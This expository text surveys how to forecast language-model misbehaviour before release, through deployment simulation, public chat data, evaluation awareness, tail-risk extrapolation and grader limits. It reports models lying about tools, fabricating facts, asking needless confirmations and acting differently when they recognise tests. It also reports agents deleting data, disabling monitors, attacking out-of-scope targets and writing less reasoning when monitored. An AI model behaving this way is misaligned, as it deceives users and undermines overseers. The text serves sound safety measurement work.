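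That average can hide serious failures. If 90% of the population is familiar, the lists could average 90% by including the right label for every familiar input and missing it for every unfamiliar one. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of the labelled target sample to train a second model that predicts where the classifier will fail, so the lists can be longer there. They use the rest of the sample to set the cutoff, so the average guarantee holds however bad the second model is.

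A guarantee for each class separately requires many more labels. Han and colleagues, who showed that unlabelled target inputs cannot provide one without needlessly long lists, also worked out how many labels are enough. With K classes and a tolerance of ε for the error in each cutoff, the number needed per class is proportional to log K / ε², and they prove that no method using a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate. The log K factor arises because the guarantee must hold for every class at once. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of labels needed.

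The procedure sets a cutoff for a class only when that class has enough labelled examples. Otherwise it includes the class in every list, which is safe but uninformative. For 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, the minimum is 57 examples per class with ten classes (570 in total) and 101 per class with a thousand classes (101,000 in total). With only the minimum number of examples, the cutoff is the highest score in the class, so the lists will often be longer than necessary.

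These counts assume that the analyst can collect examples class by class, which is difficult without labels. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a hospital that chooses patients at random will need to label about 5,700 to find 57 with the disease.

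## Forecasting a language model's misbehaviour before release

A company about to release a language model has no sample of real use to test it on, because nobody has used the model yet. A hospital that doubts an image classifier, by contrast, can label some of its own images. The company wants to know how often the model will, for example, help someone plan a violent act or claim to have run a search it never ran. In ChatGPT, each behaviour of this kind occurs in one to a few hundred of every 100,000 replies.

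Companies have mostly looked for these failures using prompts that people wrote or chose to provoke them. OpenAI has a set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real requests that led its earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

How often a behaviour occurs in use is an average over the prompts that people send:

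rate in use = Σ (share of traffic that is prompt x) × (chance of the behaviour on x)

A set of difficult prompts contains different shares of each kind of prompt than ordinary use does. A survey statistician would correct for this by dividing each prompt's result by its chance of selection, but nobody recorded those chances, and most ordinary prompts had no chance of being selected. The table compares the two rates for GPT-5.1, using figures from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

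| Disallowed content | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | 125 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 38.0 | 418 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | 1,300 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 2.0 | 0 |

The ratio varies so much that no single conversion factor would turn the test results into rates in use.

Picking prompts by past failures also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1% of prompts, but on unrelated ones. The old model would fail on 100% of a test set built from its own failures, and the new model on 1%, although they are equally safe.

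### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested an alternative called deployment simulation. They randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions, checks every new reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags for each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to measure how accurate the forecast was.

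Bottou and colleagues needed weights to test a new ad rule because they could not ask past users to click again. A company forecasting a language model's misbehaviour is studying the model's own replies, which it can generate.

Even then, the forecast is right only if people send the new model much the same messages as they sent the old one, and the new model responds to a given conversation in the simulation as it would in the real product. A change in the mix of messages is a covariate shift. If the simulated product differs from the real one, the same conversation can lead to different replies, which is a concept shift.

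Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5 series models. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of the traffic. They tracked 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content and 9 mostly for deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as inventing tool results.

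The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### Right about direction, less so about rates

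Nine of the disallowed-content categories also have a Challenging Prompts score. Over three releases, this gives 27 cases in which to predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

That gap comes partly from one category, extremism. Every model scored zero on the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change in three comparisons and was wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

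The forecast rates were usually fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5×, which means that half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 across the three releases. But a high correlation is easy to get when some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every behaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model.

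The registered test scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored no better on average than that simple assumption (p = 0.66), though it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. The table shows six of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
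| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. But the score weights large misses on common behaviours most heavily, so the failure on fabricated facts slightly outweighed this success.

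Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour by a factor of 21 and predicted that it would fall, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit the method's reliability in its current form.

They also point out that the simulation beat the previous rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the previous rate is bound to be a poor forecast where the rate has changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

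The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047) when the Challenging Prompts results were converted into rates using earlier releases. The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before the release were not significantly better than either alternative. There is reasonable evidence that the simulation can detect large changes, but not that a company should trust its figure for any one behaviour.

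### Where the errors came from

After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two possible sources of error. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which gives a third rate between the forecast and the real one:

forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ real rate)

Both rates in the first bracket come from the simulation, so the bracket measures the effect of the change in what users sent. The second bracket compares simulated and real replies to the same mix of conversations, so it measures how much the simulation differs from the product. The two effects can partly cancel each other out.

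The mismatch between the simulation and the product caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The total error for calculator hacking was 21×, so the mismatch must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting difficulty, because web search results change as the web changes.

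Importance weights could not have corrected this, since they change only how much each conversation counts. But a company can look for it before a release by simulating a model that is already in use and comparing the result with that model's real traffic.

Changing prompts had a smaller effect than one might expect, although these releases were all similar products. Williams and colleagues warn that the result is no evidence about a model with substantially new abilities, which people might use in new ways. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. The typical variation within one deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model) may explain some of it. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period, but they now think the most recent ones would have been better.

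### Agents that use tools

Simulation is harder for coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For tasks from OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the response to each tool call.

To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge model the real and simulated continuations of the same task and asked which was real. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. With the simplest version of the simulator, it did so only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They had adjusted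 the simulator's instructions over several rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might still notice differences.

OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, for actions such as deleting stored data without asking and disabling a monitoring system. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the tasks came from OpenAI's employees, so the rates would not carry over to outside customers.

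### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The people in these conversations got free access to older models in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues ran the three newer models on 100,000 of the conversations. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

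The result is surprisingly good for such old data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that about two thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Calculator hacking, which no model in WildChat could have shown, appeared in GPT-5.1's new replies at a rate similar to the real one.

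WildChat was much less reliable for agentic behaviour, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme misses probably explain this ratio, because the average error for all misaligned behaviour was only 3.6× after smoothing. WildChat was less reliable here because its short chats from 2023 contain few situations in which an agent could go wrong.

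They also had a judge model rate 15 models from four companies on WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that invents high-stakes test scenarios, and the two sets of scores ranked them almost identically. Everyday failures may help predict dangerous ones, or common failures, such as inventing facts, may drive both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll say they do not know which explanation is correct.

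### When the model recognises a test

Even a test with the right mix of requests can give the wrong misbehaviour rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests of a certain kind in ordinary use, but with none when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test prompt, the test will show no failures. Giving some prompts more weight than others would still produce an estimate of 0%, because the model failed on none of them.

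In the first section's terms, the type of shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the request, its distribution can be the same in testing and in use while the model responds differently, which is a concept shift. If the input also includes signs of being tested, hardly any test inputs look like ordinary use, so the two distributions barely overlap. In either case, reweighting the test prompts cannot recover the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use.

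Traditional tests are often easy to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work, in a fresh session, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mislabelled as tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that 5.1% of simulated deployments were labelled as tests, close to the rate for real conversations.

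These figures show that the model can recognise tests when asked to, but not that it notices them unprompted or acts differently as a result. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The model mentioned being under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

The advantage of simulated deployments may be shrinking, at least for agents. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's better result, but the exclusion would miss any awareness that the model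 did not write down.

The resulting bias can make a test understate or overstate the danger in real use. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs of one simulated task. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, so Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises whose instructions did not mention internet access. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes this, the test overstates the danger.

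### Failures too rare to show up

A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If the simulation shows no failures, the real rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. A model that answers a billion requests a day could then fail 3,000 times daily. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

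New kinds of misbehaviour have to be common enough to be noticed. An automated search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, with a threshold of ten cases, found no new kind. A behaviour that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers concluded that no new misbehaviour was that common, but this assumes that the search never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases. They have little evidence for that assumption. The search would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that was the most common misaligned behaviour in that release.

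A developer can find rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards, as in a survey. Suppose all the failures that occur once in 10 million conversations come from an identifiable 0.1% of traffic. The failure rate within that traffic is 1 in 10,000, so a million conversations sampled from it would contain about 100 failures. Multiplying the observed rate by 0.001 gives the overall rate. But this method would miss any failures in the other 99.9%, so the developer needs to know in advance which traffic is risky. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as future work.

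### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to forecast failures. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the behaviour being studied. They then predict the highest p among many more queries.

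The method turns p into a score, which rises as p rises:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b

when ψ is large. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score that about one query in n will exceed, which serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n queries. As a result, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this example, the first two rows come from a test and the line supplies the others.

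| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful reply, p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |

The researchers tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, and these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

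Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest p would exceed one half.

The main assumption is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to a larger sample from the same source, not to a different population. Attackers who change their approach after release would break this assumption. The test must also be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, so the line will almost certainly describe only the other kinds.

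### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Measuring a very small p takes many replies. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 times, 500 ordinary samples have only a 5% chance of including one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance weights. They sample replies from an unsafe version of the model and weight each by

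weight = probability of the reply under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

The estimate of p is the total weight of the harmful replies divided by the number of replies sampled. If the unsafe version gives harmful replies half the time, about 250 of 500 samples will be harmful. If those 250 have an average weight of 0.0002, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

The researchers create the unsafe version by activation steering. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to that activity while the model writes. Both versions compute the probability of every word, so the weights are known exactly, as they were for Bing's random reserves.

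But a reply's weight is the product of one ratio for each word, so over a long reply it can vary enormously, as it did for the sepsis records. Angell and colleagues limit this variation by generating only the opening of a reply with the unsafe version and the rest with the real model, where every ratio is 1. They also blend the two versions' word probabilities, which ensures overlap but doesn't ensure that a few hundred samples will include every important kind of harmful reply.

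Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples in tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Across the study, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

Results for one wording of a request are a poor guide to results for another. The researchers had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Llama 3.1, the most effective rewording raised the chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The researchers also used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, with good results. This test was fairly easy because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both parts.

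The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before they answer. They also used fixed sets of prompts, so the estimates show how risky each prompt is but not how often people will send it.

### What the grader can see

All of these rates depend on a grader, and when a behaviour is rare, small grading errors can greatly distort its measured rate. For GPT-5.4, the measured rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 safe reply in 10,000 would give a rate of 10 per 100,000 for a model that never misbehaved. Comparing the forecast with real traffic would not reveal the mistake, because the same grader would make it in both. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but a close match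 between the forecast and the rate after release shows only that the simulation predicted the number of flags.

Some behaviours are hard to identify from the reply alone. For example, OpenAI counts a reply as fabricating facts only if the model's reasoning indicates that what it tells the user is not true. Outside researchers usually cannot see this reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader in the WildChat test, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

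Access to the reasoning helps only if the reasoning is informative. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessors' did, and that Astra can do more without writing any reasoning. Telling it about a monitor sometimes led it to write much less reasoning. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags in the coding simulation because it behaved better, because its reasoning revealed less, or both. Less revealing reasoning is a more plausible explanation for deception and concealed uncertainty, where the same reply can be an honest mistake or a lie. It is less plausible for the serious flags, because a grader can see a deleted file or a disabled monitor in the record of the model's actions.
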